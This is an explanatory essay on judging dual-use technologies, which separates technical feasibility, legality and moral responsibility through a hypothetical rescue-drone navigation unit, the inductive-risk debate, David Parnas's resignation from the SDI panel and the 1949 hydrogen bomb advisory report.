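# Separating technical feasibility, legality and moral responsibility when judging whether a dual-use technology should be built

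## What are the three questions, and who is expected to answer each?

A dual-use technology is one with both beneficial and seriously harmful uses. Nuclear physics is the standard example, because the wartime research that produced the atomic bomb also led to nuclear power. Anyone deciding whether to build such a technology faces three questions: whether it can be built (feasibility), whether the law allows it (legality), and whether they should take part in building it (participation).

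Suppose a mountain rescue service asks a small company for a navigation unit that would let a drone fly through smoke and cloud without satellite signals and arrive within two metres of a chosen point. The same unit would guide a drone loaded with explosives to a chosen window. An engineer reviews the available sensors and reports that the company could have a working unit in eighteen months. The company's lawyer reports that the company may sell the unit at home but needs a licence to ship it to some other countries. A programmer on the team, who has seen footage of drone attacks on apartment blocks, has to decide whether to write the code. Even if all three answer correctly, the company may still not know whether to go ahead.

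Engineers customarily judge feasibility, lawyers and officials judge legality, and whoever has to do the work decides by conscience whether to take part. Official guidance divides responsibility more widely. In *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (2026), the World Health Organization calls preventing biological risks a shared responsibility of governments, scientists, research institutions, funders, publishers and several others. It also warns that many researchers may not recognise when their own work has dual-use potential, so the people best placed to raise the question may not know it exists. Some rules also make scientists responsible for part of the legal judgment. In July 2026 the US government adopted a policy ending federal support for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning certain work that makes infectious agents more harmful or more transmissible. According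 to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research*, the policy requires scientists who lead projects to continuously check their own work against the government's categories.

### What counts as dual use

Export law mostly defines dual-use items as those with both civilian and military uses. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *"Dual use" and other types of items subject to the EAR* describes a dual-use item as one with civil applications as well as applications in terrorism, the military or weapons of mass destruction. The European Union's shorter definition covers items, including software and technology, with both civil and military purposes. According to the University of Manchester's *Who decides what is classed as dual use*, written for its researchers, British export control classifies items purely by their technical specifications, whatever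 the intended end use. If the rescue unit is accurate enough to be on the control list, it is therefore controlled regardless of why the rescue service wants it.

Health bodies and research funders more often contrast benefit with harm. Riebe, Schmid and Reuter (2026), in *Creative Uses of IT*, quote the WHO's definition of dual-use research of concern: research meant to bring a clear benefit that someone could easily misapply to do harm. This contrast and the civilian-military one classify some cases differently. A weather forecasting system has civilian and military users and does little harm in the hands of either. Software that makes convincing fraudulent emails easy to produce does harm whether or not it has a military use. Riebe and colleagues also discuss a narrower definition, proposed by the philosopher John Forge in 2010. He counts an item as dual use if weapons are not its primary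 purpose but there is a sufficient risk that someone will use it to design or make one, or a sufficient threat that someone will use it in an improvised one. They object that this leaves out harmful technology that is not part of any weapon. The *Dual-Use Readiness Model*, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology group MIT MIx, notes that the term has also come to mean start-ups that sell to both government and commercial customers, a usage that has no bearing on the ethics.

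One objection to defining dual use by benefit and harm is that almost everything qualifies. When van Miltenburg (2025), in *Dual use issues in the field of Natural Language Generation*, surveyed researchers who work on text-generating software, one of the 23 respondents called the question ridiculous and asked about the negative effects of matches, a hammer or a kitchen sink. Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023), in *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*, note that kitchen knives account for at least half of knife crimes, yet it would be very strange to hold the manufacturer responsible. They therefore count a technology as dual use only if it has a demonstrable potential for large-scale harm through malevolent or negligent use.

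That is roughly what "serious" means in the definition of dual use as benefit and serious harm. The border is vague, and probably has to be. One guided drone might kill a handful of people, but ten thousand of them, each at the price of a bicycle, could kill far more. Whether the navigation unit counts as dual use therefore depends partly on how cheaply the company can make it.

### Feasibility

Technical feasibility is whether a device with a stated performance can be made with given knowledge, time and resources. An engineer can answer "Can it be built?" only once these are specified. For example, an engineer might find that, given what the team knows now, a unit accurate to two metres is achievable for $400,000 within eighteen months. Accuracy to twenty centimetres may not be achievable on the same budget, but may be with ten times the money and four years.

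A feasibility finding carries over to other cases in only one direction. If the two-metre unit is feasible on a given budget, it is also feasible on a larger one, and a cruder unit is feasible on the same budget. A negative finding carries over to harder targets and to groups with fewer resources, but it is little guide to what a better-funded group could do or what will be possible in a later year. People reassured by an engineer's "no" often forget that a small company's failure to reach twenty centimetres is weak evidence about what an air force could do.

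Feasibility is also narrower than physical possibility, since the laws of physics permit many devices that nobody knows how to make. A feasibility finding is usually a forecast, so it could be wrong. This raises the question of how much evidence an engineer should want before answering yes or no. Philosophers call this the problem of inductive risk, the risk of error in accepting or rejecting a claim on incomplete evidence.

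Someone also has to choose the performance target, and they choose it for a purpose, even if the engineer can assess the feasibility of any target with equal detachment. "Arrive within two metres of a fixed point" serves rescue and attack about equally well, while "recognise a particular person and follow them" would suit an assassin better than most rescuers.

### Legality

The legal question is whether the law of a given jurisdiction permits making, supplying or using the technology. The answer depends on the jurisdiction, the date and the particular act, and sometimes on the person or destination involved.

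Many of these variables can matter at once under the European Union's export regulation. EUR-Lex's *Dual use export controls*, the EU's official summary, includes navigation and avionics among the items that need export authorisation, so the rescue unit might well be covered. If it is, the requirements depend on the destination. General authorisations cover exports to certain countries, including Australia, Japan and the United States, under certain conditions. For other destinations, the company may have to apply for its own licence and name the end-user and the end use. The date also matters, since the EU removed Russia from the scope of its general authorisations after the attack on Ukraine. Member states may add controls on unlisted items for reasons of public security or human rights, so companies in neighbouring member states can face different rules for identical hardware. Researchers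 can also be exporters, and sending technology electronically counts as exporting, so a programmer who emails controlled source code to a colleague abroad may be exporting it.

All of this concerns moving the unit or the know-how. Other law governs whether the company may build the unit in its own workshop. The question "may it be built?" often includes a separate, unstated question about supply.

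The July 2026 policy on biological research contains a moral claim that applies much more widely than its legal rule. The United States Government (2026) wrote in the purpose clause that research "should not be undertaken domestically or abroad in any circumstance" where the potential benefits do not outweigh the potential risks. The funding prohibition covers only federally supported work, and CIDRAP reported that an interagency group will explore what to do about privately funded research. Under this policy alone, a privately funded laboratory may continue an experiment that a federally funded one must stop, even though the pathogen is equally dangerous in both. The American Society for Microbiology disputes how the policy weighs benefits against risks and warns that the prohibitions will impede the response to future outbreaks.

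### What "responsible" means

A programmer who takes part must also ask what they would be responsible for. "Responsible" has several meanings, and people shift between them. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished four in *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968), using a story about a drunken sea captain who loses his ship. Deborah Johnson reprints the story and explains the four senses in her encyclopedia entry *Responsibility*.

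As captain, the man was responsible for the safety of his passengers and crew. This is role responsibility, the duties a person has because of a job or office. He was also responsible for the loss of the ship, because his drinking helped cause it. Hart calls this causal responsibility, and things without minds can have it too, such as the winter storms that the captain blamed. A court held him responsible for the loss of life and property. This is liability responsibility, which means being open to a legal penalty or an order to pay compensation. Doctors considered him responsible for his actions, despite a rumour that he was insane. They meant that he had capacity responsibility, the ability to understand and control what he did.

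These senses of "responsible" can easily apply to different people in the same accident. Suppose a finished navigation unit fails over a village and the drone falls on a house. Under strict liability, the company may have to pay even if it took every possible precaution. The programmer whose code failed helped cause the crash, but may owe nothing and deserve no blame. The head of testing may have neglected a clear duty of the role.

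People who ask whether the programmer would be to blame are asking about moral responsibility, which means being a fit target of praise or blame for an act or its results. None of the four is quite the same thing. On Johnson's account, which combines Hart's parts, a person is typically to blame if they had the relevant capacities, did something they were not supposed to do, and thereby caused the harm. Philosophers usually state two conditions for moral responsibility, knowledge and control. Lacey (2015), in *Responsibility without consciousness*, finds both in Hart, as the capacities to grasp what bears on one's action and to direct one's behaviour, and traces the idea back at least to Aristotle.

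Duff (2009), in *Legal and Moral Responsibility*, illustrates the control and knowledge conditions with a broken vase. If a child runs into me in your hallway and I stumble into your Ming vase, I lacked control. If I open a door and break the vase you had just put behind it, I lacked knowledge. In both cases I helped cause the damage but am not to blame. But the knowledge condition covers what a person could reasonably have been expected to know as well as what they did know. A programmer who never considered what else a precise, jam-proof drone might do therefore cannot plead ignorance if a few minutes' thought would have made it clear. A person can also be morally at fault without being criminally responsible. Duff points out that English law convicts a person of criminal damage only for intention or recklessness, while someone who breaks a vase through mere carelessness is still morally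 at fault.

Duff also distinguishes being answerable for something from being liable to blame for it, a distinction that suits the builder's position. People are answerable for something if they owe an explanation of it, and liable to blame if they have no good enough explanation to give. If I drive into your parked car, you can fairly expect me to explain why, even if it turns out that I swerved to miss a child. Similarly, a family injured in a drone attack could fairly ask the programmer for an explanation without having shown that the programmer did wrong. The control condition is the harder one to apply, because somebody else flew the drone. The problem of complicity is the question of when contributing to another person's wrong makes the contributor blameworthy.

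Most of this vocabulary is about harm already done, whereas "Should I take part?" is about what to do next. Whitbeck (2004), in *Responsibility and Creativity in Engineering*, argues that an engineer's professional responsibility is also forward-looking. The engineer is responsible for securing an end, such as public safety, and must use expert knowledge to work out how. She contrasts this with official responsibility, the duties in a job description, which an employer can transfer to someone else and which could conceivably require unethical behaviour. Professional codes are attempts to state the wider duty. On her account, the programmer cannot decide whether to take part by reading the contract.

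### From "is" to "ought"

David Hume complained in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that writers on morals move from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be without explaining the step. On the usual reading, he meant that purely factual premises can't entail a conclusion about what anyone should do, so at least one premise must be about what ought to be.

The engineer's finding is a factual premise. It supports building the navigation unit if we also accept that "we ought to build whatever saves lives at this price", but it supports not building the unit if we accept instead that "we ought not to make precise attacks cheap". These arguments differ only in their moral premise, which is the best reason for thinking that "it can be built" implies nothing by itself about whether to build it.

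Philosophers have contested the gap between "is" and "ought". John Searle, for example, argued in 1964 that if a man has uttered the words of a promise, it follows that he ought to keep it. Even if Searle was right, promising is a social practice with obligations built into it, and sensor accuracy is not. The gap therefore seems to hold for feasibility, but it proves less than it may appear to.

One limit comes from the principle that "ought" implies "can". If nobody can make the unit, nobody has a duty to make it, so a negative answer on feasibility settles the question of duty, though a positive one does not. A second limit is that Hume's point concerns only what follows from a statement. Investigating whether a weapon would work, and telling people that it would, are acts, and they can be right or wrong regardless of what the statement implies. An engineer who investigates also learns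 more about what the device could do, which makes the knowledge condition easier to meet later.

The gap also applies to law. "The export office would grant a licence" is a factual claim about officials and statutes and, like the engineer's report, does not entail "we ought to build it". Anyone who gives legality ethical weight needs a further premise, such as that citizens owe obedience to a fair legal system, or that a legislature's decision is good evidence of what is acceptable.

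### The view under test

On this view, judging that a device is technically feasible is usually neither right nor wrong in itself, and it doesn't settle whether the device should be built. The decisions that matter morally are a society's decision to permit the device by law and an individual's decision to help make it.

Apart from Hume's argument, treating feasibility as a separate question can also help keep technical assessments accurate. An engineer may be tempted to call a weapon impossible because they hate the idea, or easy because they love the problem. Separating the questions gives them a reason to report what they found. It also lets a person acknowledge that a technology would work and still refuse to help build it.

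The claim about feasibility would be weakened if engineers could not reach their answer without moral judgement, for instance about how bad it would be to be wrong, or if reaching or announcing the answer itself put people in danger. Because the claim includes the word "usually", such cases would count against it only if they were common or concentrated among the most dangerous technologies, where it is little reassurance that the rule holds for kettles and bridges.

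Clear cases of lawful building that was wrong, or of unlawful building that was right, would weaken the claim about legality. Differences in law between countries already weaken it somewhat, since a drone can do the same harm on either side of a border. As Riebe and colleagues summarise them, the European Commission's 2019 guidelines for trustworthy AI treat being lawful and being ethical as separate requirements, alongside being robust. A defender of the claim could reply that legality counts towards the moral judgment without settling it, but would then have to explain how much it counts and why.

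Individual participation would matter less morally if refusing made no difference because someone equally able would take the job (the replaceability argument). It would also matter less if the most important decisions were made by people who never touch the device, such as the funders, publishers and officials on the WHO's list. And when hundreds of people each supply a small part, anyone who emphasizes individual participation has to explain how responsible a person is if their part alone would have harmed no one.

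## Is the judgement that something can be built morally neutral?

When an engineer tells the drone company that its navigation unit is feasible, she makes a claim about sensors, money and time. She has also decided that her evidence is strong enough to support the claim, and has told people who will act on it. Someone who denies that feasibility judgements are morally neutral could mean the content of the claim, the standard of proof behind it, or the act of announcing it. The case for neutrality is much stronger for the content than for the other two.

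### The content of the claim

The claim "This team could build a unit accurate to two metres in eighteen months for $400,000" is true or false regardless of what anyone wants. A pacifist and an arms dealer can both accept it after seeing the same test flights. If they disagree, more test flights will probably settle the matter, but no number of flights would settle whether the company should sell to a militia. Because an "is" does not by itself imply an "ought", the pacifist can accept the claim without accepting that the unit should be built.

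There are good reasons to want experts to keep their moral values out of such claims. Dressel's *Inductive risk* (2022) discusses two that defenders of value-free science have had in mind. The more familiar is the risk of wishful thinking, since wanting something to be true doesn't make it more likely. The other is autonomy, since people rely on experts to learn what their options are, and an expert whose values shape the findings removes options from people who never agreed to that. An engineer who fears what armies would do with the unit, and so reports that it is impossible, takes the decision away from the mountain rescue service.

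In the 1960s the systems planner Hasan Ozbekhan made a complaint that can look like a denial of all this. His *The Triumph of Technology* is subtitled "'Can' Implies 'Ought'", which reverses the principle that "ought" implies "can". He complained that a civilisation that sees technology as triumphant treats the discovery that something can be done as a reason to do it.

Ozbekhan was describing the inference as a habit, not defending it. Where people have this habit, an engineer who says that something can be built shifts the burden of argument onto those who would rather not build it. The habit isn't universal. In 1995, governments agreed to ban blinding laser weapons even though engineers knew how to make them. But an engineer who knows that her employer has the habit can predict what will follow if she says that something can be built, and this is relevant to how she announces her judgement,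 though not to whether it is true.

### How sure is sure enough?

The best-known attack on neutrality concerns the standard of proof. In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, the philosopher Richard Rudner (1953) wanted an argument that would apply even to a perfect scientist. He therefore began by dismissing easier arguments, such as that scientists choose which problems to study and that they have prejudices. A defender of neutrality can grant both points and reply that choosing a problem comes before the science and that a perfect scientist would have no prejudices.

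Rudner argued that scientists, as scientists, make value judgements. Their job includes accepting or rejecting hypotheses, and since no evidence completely verifies a hypothesis, they have to decide when the evidence is strong enough to accept one. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be, and Rudner meant bad "in the typically ethical sense". In his example, we would want to be very sure that the dose of a toxic ingredient in a drug was not lethal before accepting that the drug was safe, but much less sure before accepting that a batch of belt buckles was free of defects.

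Rudner thought the point applied far beyond factories. He wrote that it would be interesting to know how high a probability the Manhattan Project scientists required for the hypothesis that no uncontrollable chain reaction would occur, before they set off the first atomic bomb or first took the Chicago reactor above its critical level. He also wanted to know why they thought that probability was high enough, and whether they had consciously considered the problem in this form. He did not answer these questions or claim to describe how working scientists behave, which he left to sociology and psychology. He argued that any adequate account of scientific method must include the value judgement, and that scientists who make it unconsciously leave part of their method out of control.

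Statisticians face this problem when they choose a significance level, which caps the risk of declaring an effect where there is none. In *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?*, the philosopher Henschen (2021) describes an invented experiment on dioxin, an industrial pollutant. Of 100 dosed rats, 25 develop malignant changes in the liver, compared with 15 of 100 undosed rats. If dioxin were harmless, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 4 per cent of the time. From the same data, a researcher who works at the 5 per cent level will therefore announce that dioxin causes liver cancer, while one who works at the 1 per cent level will not.

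A feasibility forecast has the same structure, and a little arithmetic gives the threshold. Call it a false yes if the engineer says that the unit will work and it doesn't, and a false no if she says that it won't and it would have. Let p be the probability that it will work. If she says yes, her expected cost is (1 − p) times the cost of a false yes. If she says no, it is p times the cost of a false no. Saying yes has the lower expected cost only if

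p > (cost of a false yes) / (cost of a false yes + cost of a false no).

Suppose she puts p at 0.6. If she says yes, the rescue service will disband a ground team, and if the unit then fails, injured climbers will have nobody to fetch them. A false no leaves the service as it is now. If the loss from a false yes is 9 and the loss from a false no is 1, the threshold is 9/10, or 0.9, so she should say no. Saying yes has an expected loss of 0.4 × 9 = 3.6, while saying no has an expected loss of only 0.6 × 1 = 0.6.

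Now a ministry asks her the same question because it has to decide whether to protect hospitals against drones that nobody can jam. A false yes wastes some money on netting, and a false no leaves the hospitals open to attack. The second error is nine times as bad as the first, so the threshold falls to 0.1 and she should say yes, even though her view of the sensors has not changed.

Dual-use technologies make this situation common, because the people who hope to use a device and the people who fear it both ask whether it works. The burden of proof also matters. Before the Challenger shuttle launch in 1986, engineers worried about the cold found they had to prove the launch unsafe, when they were used to proving it safe.

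### Reporting the probability instead

The engineer can avoid choosing a threshold herself by giving both clients the probability, 0.6, and letting each apply its own. The scientists who advised the US government on the hydrogen bomb in 1949 did something similar when they put the chance of success within five years at better than even.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, made this the general rule. He agreed that accepting a hypothesis would require value judgements and concluded that scientists should not accept hypotheses at all, because no single acceptance can suit everyone who relies on it. Suppose tests suggest that a batch of polio vaccine is free of active virus. The evidence may be good enough for a vet who wants to inoculate a pet monkey but too weak for a doctor who wants to inoculate a child. If the scientist accepts the hypothesis, the doctor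 gets bad advice, and if the scientist rejects it, the vet does. Always using the strictest standard would be wrong for everyone with less at stake. The scientist can serve both by reporting a single probability. The rescue service and the ministry are in much the same position as the vet and the doctor.

Jeffrey acknowledged that his proposal needs a satisfactory theory of how evidence confers probability, and that it would be hard to use even with one. He also acknowledged that it looks nothing like ordinary science, since physics textbooks print Maxwell's equations as laws, with no probability attached.

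Rudner anticipated this reply. He argued that reporting a probability of 0.6 means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 0.6, which again requires a value judgement. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, though he considered Rudner's objection one of the weightiest against his view. Jeffrey's answer seems to start a regress, with a probability of 0.6 that the unit works, a probability of 0.8 that the 0.6 is right, and so on.

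Henschen replies that the regress is short in practice. In the rat experiment, the probability of the main hypothesis depends on some statistical assumptions. How far to trust the result also depends on how evenly the experimenters divided up the rats and how accurately the pathologists read the livers. The regress ends with these two factors, which researchers can estimate roughly without declaring anything true.

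That seems right, but somebody still decided that the pathologists' work needed no further checking, and checking matters more when a mistake would kill people. Similarly, the drone engineer chose to stop after forty test flights, though four hundred would have given a better estimate. The value judgement has become smaller and less visible, but I doubt anyone can remove it entirely.

### Believing and acting

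Isaac Levi, in papers of 1960 and 1962, defended neutrality differently. According to Henschen, Levi distinguished deciding what to believe from deciding how to act, and held that only decisions about action need moral values. On this view, a scientist as such only has to decide what to believe, and seeks only the truth. This requires having no preference about which hypothesis turns out true and treating all possible errors as equally serious.

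The second requirement looks impossible to meet, because a test that makes one kind of error rarer usually makes the other more common. Levi answered that a scientist whose results fall short of the significance level should suspend judgement. Staying undecided about a real effect is then not a mistake, so the only error left is announcing an effect that does not exist. The significance level then measures how cautious the scientist is in looking for the truth.

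Levi pointed out that his defence is incompatible with Jeffrey's, because a scientist who only assigns probabilities never decides what to believe. But the distinction between believing something and acting on it is familiar. An engineer can reasonably say that she thinks the unit will work but wouldn't send her own children up the mountain with it.

Dressel makes the issue more exact by imagining a perfect scientist who gives consequences for science a weight of T and all other consequences a weight of 1 − T. Suppose a false yes and a false no each do 1 unit of harm to science, but do 9 units and 1 unit to everyone else. If T is 1, only science counts, the threshold for a yes is 0.5, and a probability of 0.6 is enough. If T is 0.5, the weighted harms are 5 and 1, the threshold rises to about 0.83, and the same probability leads to a no. With these numbers, the answer changes from yes to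 no once the rest of the world gets more than about 6 per cent of the weight.

The perfect scientist doesn't have to choose a T below 1, so Dressel concludes that Rudner's argument fails to show that scientists must make moral judgements, though he thinks it does show that they sometimes should. Someone might object that setting T at 1 is itself a moral choice to disregard the people a mistake would hurt. Dressel answers that ignoring a consequence is different from causing it, and that a funding agency may ignore what a rejection does to an applicant's career. The comparison is less convincing for the rescue service, because it would disband its ground team without knowing that the engineer had not taken the climbers into account.

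Levi's position fits some research well. Physicists demanded very strong evidence before announcing the Higgs boson, and Henschen can explain this without appealing to moral values, since a false discovery would have misdirected later research. But clients usually commission a feasibility study to learn whether they can rely on the device, rather than to find out what an engineer believes.

### Experts whom other people believe

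Douglas, the most influential modern defender of Rudner's conclusion, argues in *Values in Science* that scientists speak with authority and can mostly expect people to believe them. Like everyone else, they have a duty not to be reckless or negligent, so before making a claim they should consider how people will use it and what would happen if it were wrong. For example, modest evidence may be enough to recommend a new drug for a disease that is usually fatal and has no treatment, but doctors can reasonably demand more if the disease is mild and they can already treat it.

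Douglas guards against wishful thinking by distinguishing two roles for values. In a direct role, a value is itself a reason for a choice, as when a scientist refuses to use a method because it would make animals suffer. In an indirect role, it helps determine whether the evidence is sufficient. Douglas allows moral values only the indirect role when scientists assess evidence. The drone engineer may therefore ask for more test flights because a false yes would leave climbers stranded, but she may not count her horror of drone attacks as evidence that the sensors are poor. If two hundred good flights don't persuade her, either she thinks a false yes is overwhelmingly worse than a false no or she is treating her values as evidence. Douglas would stop relying on her in either case.

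She also argues against the idea that experts can report a probability without making judgements of their own. In studies of dioxin, toxicologists disagreed about whether some slides of rat liver showed cancer, and three evaluations took place over twelve years. Repeating the study would have cost millions of dollars. Somebody had to decide how to count the doubtful slides before there was a result. Similarly, if a gust blows the drone into a tree, the engineer has to decide whether to count the flight as a failure of the unit or leave it out as bad luck.

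Henschen's remedy is to calculate the result twice, once with every doubtful slide counted as cancer and once with none. That works if there are few doubtful slides, but if there are many, the two results may be too far apart to help anyone decide, and the client will ask the engineer for her best guess.

Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's own argument was faulty but defends a version of his conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers. She argues that these scientists have to make value judgements because of the format in which they must communicate their results. Suppose the ministry's form has boxes for "low", "medium" and "high" feasibility, with "high" starting at two thirds, and the engineer's estimate is between 0.55 and 0.75. The engineer has to tick a box, and her evidence doesn't settle which, so it is reasonable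 for her to ask which mistake would be worse.

It would help if experts gave conditional advice. Henschen takes up a proposal for this by the philosopher Gerhard Schurz. For example, seismologists who put the chance of a strong earthquake at 5 per cent would tell residents to leave home if being indoors during one would be at least about twenty times as bad as leaving for nothing. This is the threshold calculation, but the residents judge how bad each outcome would be. Schurz contrasts such advice with the reassurance given before the L'Aquila earthquake of 2009. An Italian court sentenced a group of experts to six years in prison over that reassurance, but an appeal later cleared all but one of them.

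An engineer can come close to neutrality if she reports a probability, says how uncertain it is and explains how she treated the doubtful flights. A plain yes or no is neutral only when the evidence is so strong that no plausible view of how bad each error would be could change the answer. At a probability of 0.999, a false yes would have to be 999 times as bad as a false no before she should decline to say yes. The evidence for most claims about kettles and bridges is that strong. With new and dangerous technologies, the probability is often middling and one error much worse than the other, so a plain answer is least likely to be neutral for the technologies people most want one about.

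### Parnas and missile defence

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan called on scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The resulting Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or "Star Wars", aimed to destroy ballistic missiles in flight. In May 1985 its managers invited the computer scientist David Parnas to join a panel advising on its computing problems for $1,000 a day, as he recalls in *SDI: A Violation of Professional Responsibility* (Parnas, 1988). He resigned on 28 June with a letter and eight short essays, which he published as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985).

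David Parnas wrote that his conclusions about the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) did not rest on political or policy judgements. He had consulted on defence projects for years and, unlike many academic critics of SDI, had not objected to such work before. His argument began with why software is unreliable. Engineers can describe most traditional machines with continuous functions, so a small change in input produces a small change in output, and sound analysis can rule out surprises. Software has a vast number of distinct states and lacks this continuity. Programmers make it dependable by testing it, using it and correcting the errors they find.

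Nobody could test the SDI system under realistic conditions before a nuclear attack. The software would have to distinguish warheads from decoys whose characteristics the enemy could change on the day, and it would depend on a network that the enemy might already have damaged in unpredictable ways. The battle would be too short for anyone to fix a bug. Parnas wrote that, given the job and all the resources he wanted, "I could not do it", and he did not expect twenty years of research to change that.

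Parnas argued that nobody could ever have good grounds for trusting the software, though he had not proved that it would fail. He took Reagan's goal to require extremely high confidence. That standard makes sense if wrongly judging the system feasible might lead a government to rely on a shield that lets warheads through. But the standard followed from the goal, and someone who wanted only to stop some missiles and complicate an attack could have accepted much weaker evidence. Parnas could therefore be as impartial as he claimed, even though his answer depended heavily on a moral and strategic judgement made by others.

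Many people thought the project feasible. The panel that Parnas had left, chaired by the computer scientist Danny Cohen, reported in December 1985 that the software was achievable if designers chose a loosely coordinated system over a tightly centralised one. This was a serious reply, because a system with less interdependent parts is easier to test in pieces and can survive the loss of some of them, but it did not supply a realistic test of the whole. Another supporter, writing in The Scientist's *The APS Report*, believed that SDI's merits would inevitably emerge during development if it received adequate funding and support. That is a weaker reply, because its author could blame any failure on a lack of money.

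Some scientists had a moral reason to hope that the project would work. The Online Ethics Center quotes a group who found defence "morally preferable" to a standoff between offensive forces, which they thought was growing more dangerous as missiles became more accurate and more countries acquired nuclear weapons. They also feared an accidental launch. If they were right, wrongly judging that the system could not be built might have left people exposed to these dangers. But their argument was not evidence that the software would work, and they were careful to speak of what a "successful" system could do.

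By 1987 the argument had spread well beyond software. *SDI: Two Views of Professional Responsibility* (Cohen and Parnas, 1987) presents one case for building the system on defence grounds and another for cancelling it because it would be destabilising. Disputes about feasibility can easily hide disagreements of this kind. The philosopher Hallvard Hodne Sandve argued in a 2023 seminar at the University of Oslo that, at least in political theory, talk of feasibility can misrepresent moral issues as technical ones.

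The United States never built the shield that Reagan described. This only weakly supports Parnas, because the programme had many other technical problems and the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. Some of his evidence is also out of date. In 1985 he had seen mathematical proofs of correctness only for programs of well under 500 lines, but in 2009 researchers completed one for an operating-system kernel of nearly 9,000 lines. But such a proof needs a specification to check the program against, and his objection that nobody could write a trustworthy one for SDI does not depend on the program's length.

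### Announcing the answer

Parnas resigned publicly. He published his essays and, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Doubting Consultant Quits ‘Star Wars’ Panel* (1985), said he would stake his professional reputation on the research failing. He presented this as a professional duty. The subtitle of *Warum ich an SDI nicht mitarbeite* ("Why I am not working on SDI") (Parnas, 1987) describes it as a view of professional responsibility. An adviser who believes a project cannot succeed, but keeps taking a fee to help plan it, gives the people paying for it a false impression. Some supporters said SDI deserved funding even if it never produced a defence, because it would produce good research. Parnas devoted his eighth essay to rejecting this, arguing that military funding of such research was inefficient and ineffective.

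Even an expert with the facts and enough evidence should not always speak up. Saying that a dangerous device will work tells rivals that their effort won't be wasted. After August 1945, no government had to wonder whether an atomic bomb was possible. The drone engineer might be right to report her finding to the ministry in confidence but keep it out of a trade magazine, even though it would be equally true in both places.

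A finding that something cannot be built gives rivals less help, but announcing it can still do harm if it is wrong. In 1986 Jay Orear, a member of the American Physical Society, proposed that its council warn the public that "no amount of effort and cost" could provide an effective defence of the population against nuclear weapons. As the proposal implied, physicists who believed this had some responsibility to say so while the government was spending heavily on the opposite assumption. But the claim covers every future budget and design, and a learned society has more authority than one consultant. The council would have needed stronger evidence for that warning than for saying that no existing proposal would work.

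## Can feasibility be settled without building the thing?

The drone company can learn a lot about its navigation unit by testing sensors one at a time, long before it has anything to sell. But the scientists who advised the US government on the hydrogen bomb in 1949 thought the only way to be sure the bomb would work was to build one and set it off. If they were right, the government had to decide whether it should build the bomb before it could be sure the bomb would work.

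A hydrogen bomb, or "Super", uses an atomic bomb to ignite fusion in heavy forms of hydrogen. After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, some prominent American physicists and politicians pressed for a crash programme to build the Super. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of nuclear weapons, asked the nine scientists on its General Advisory Committee what to do. Their chairman was J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos. Eight of them met in Washington for a weekend, and the General Advisory Committee (1949) reported on 30 October.

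### Building as the only proof

In the technical estimate in Part II of the report, the committee wrote that no experiment "short of actual test" would add much to anyone's confidence that a given design would work, and that more theory would help but could not be decisive. Many tests might be needed to find a workable design or to establish beyond reasonable doubt that there wasn't one, so even showing that the device was infeasible might have required setting off several.

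The members declined to put a probability on any particular design, but they thought that "an imaginative and concerted attack" had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. This is close to Jeffrey's later recommendation to give a probability instead of a verdict. The advice was honest, but a government that wanted certainty would have to pay to build the bomb.

*In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) quotes a talk that Norris Bradbury, Oppenheimer's successor at Los Alamos, gave in October 1945. Bradbury called "feasible" a "weasel word" because it covers everything from laboratory experiments to actual construction, and said that only building a thing finally settles whether it is feasible. Even so, he said that someday someone had to know the answer, and he compared nuclear weapons to cancer, which people study without wanting to catch it.

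By January 1950, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed forces, had estimated that developing a single weapon to determine feasibility would cost $100 million to $200 million.

Secretary of State Dean Acheson tried to separate the question of feasibility from the decision to produce the weapon. According to *Norris Bradbury and Edward Teller* (Meade, 2018), he drafted one recommendation that the Commission determine the weapon's technical feasibility, and another that would have let President Truman put off deciding whether to produce more bombs than the test required. Acheson dropped the second after Defense Secretary Louis Johnson objected, and Truman approved the rest in a seven-minute meeting on 31 January 1950. Truman had formally ordered an investigation of feasibility, but in practice he had ordered a bomb, without the provision for deciding later whether to produce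 more.

How much someone has to build to be sure a design will work depends on how far it departs from what people already understand. The committee's claim about testing was true of a weapon unlike anything that existed, but it is less true of a new version of a familiar device. The first full test of a hydrogen bomb, codenamed Mike, took place in November 1952. Los Alamos then designed four deliverable weapons for emergency use by 1954, and Meade reports that one of them entered the stockpile untested.

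### What a demonstration tells everyone else

Six members, including Oppenheimer and the Harvard president James Conant, signed a majority annex to the report. They wrote that mankind would be "far better off" if nobody, not even their own side, showed that such a weapon could work, at least until world opinion changed.

A successful test shows outsiders that a technology can work. Suppose a rival government thinks there is a one in five chance that a weapon can work, values having it at 100, and would have to spend 40 to try. The expected return is 20, so it doesn't try. Then another country tests one successfully. The rival now puts the chance that the weapon can work at nearly 1 and the expected return at nearly 100, so it starts a programme without having seen the design. It may also spend less, because it knows that at least one of the available ideas works. Others learn much less from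 a failed test, since they may put the failure down to a poor design.

Oppenheimer seems to have reasoned along these lines. The physicist Luis Alvarez, who favoured building the hydrogen bomb, had lunch with him during the October meeting and recalled him saying that the Soviets would build it if the United States did, but not otherwise. In 1954 Oppenheimer said he had thought the Soviet atomic effort "quite imitative" and had expected their hydrogen bomb work to be the same.

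How much a rival learns from a demonstration depends on what it already believes. Soviet physicists, including Andrei Sakharov, had been working on a hydrogen bomb since at least 1948, so the Soviet Union already thought one likely enough to justify the work. The United States would therefore have withheld less than the majority hoped by not demonstrating a bomb.

There was also some tension in the committee's advice. It wanted the government to declassify enough to publicly renounce the weapon and explain that nobody could explore it "without developing it and proof-firing it", while leaving out how the bomb would be ignited. But a government that publicly renounces a weapon also shows its rivals that its experts take the weapon seriously.

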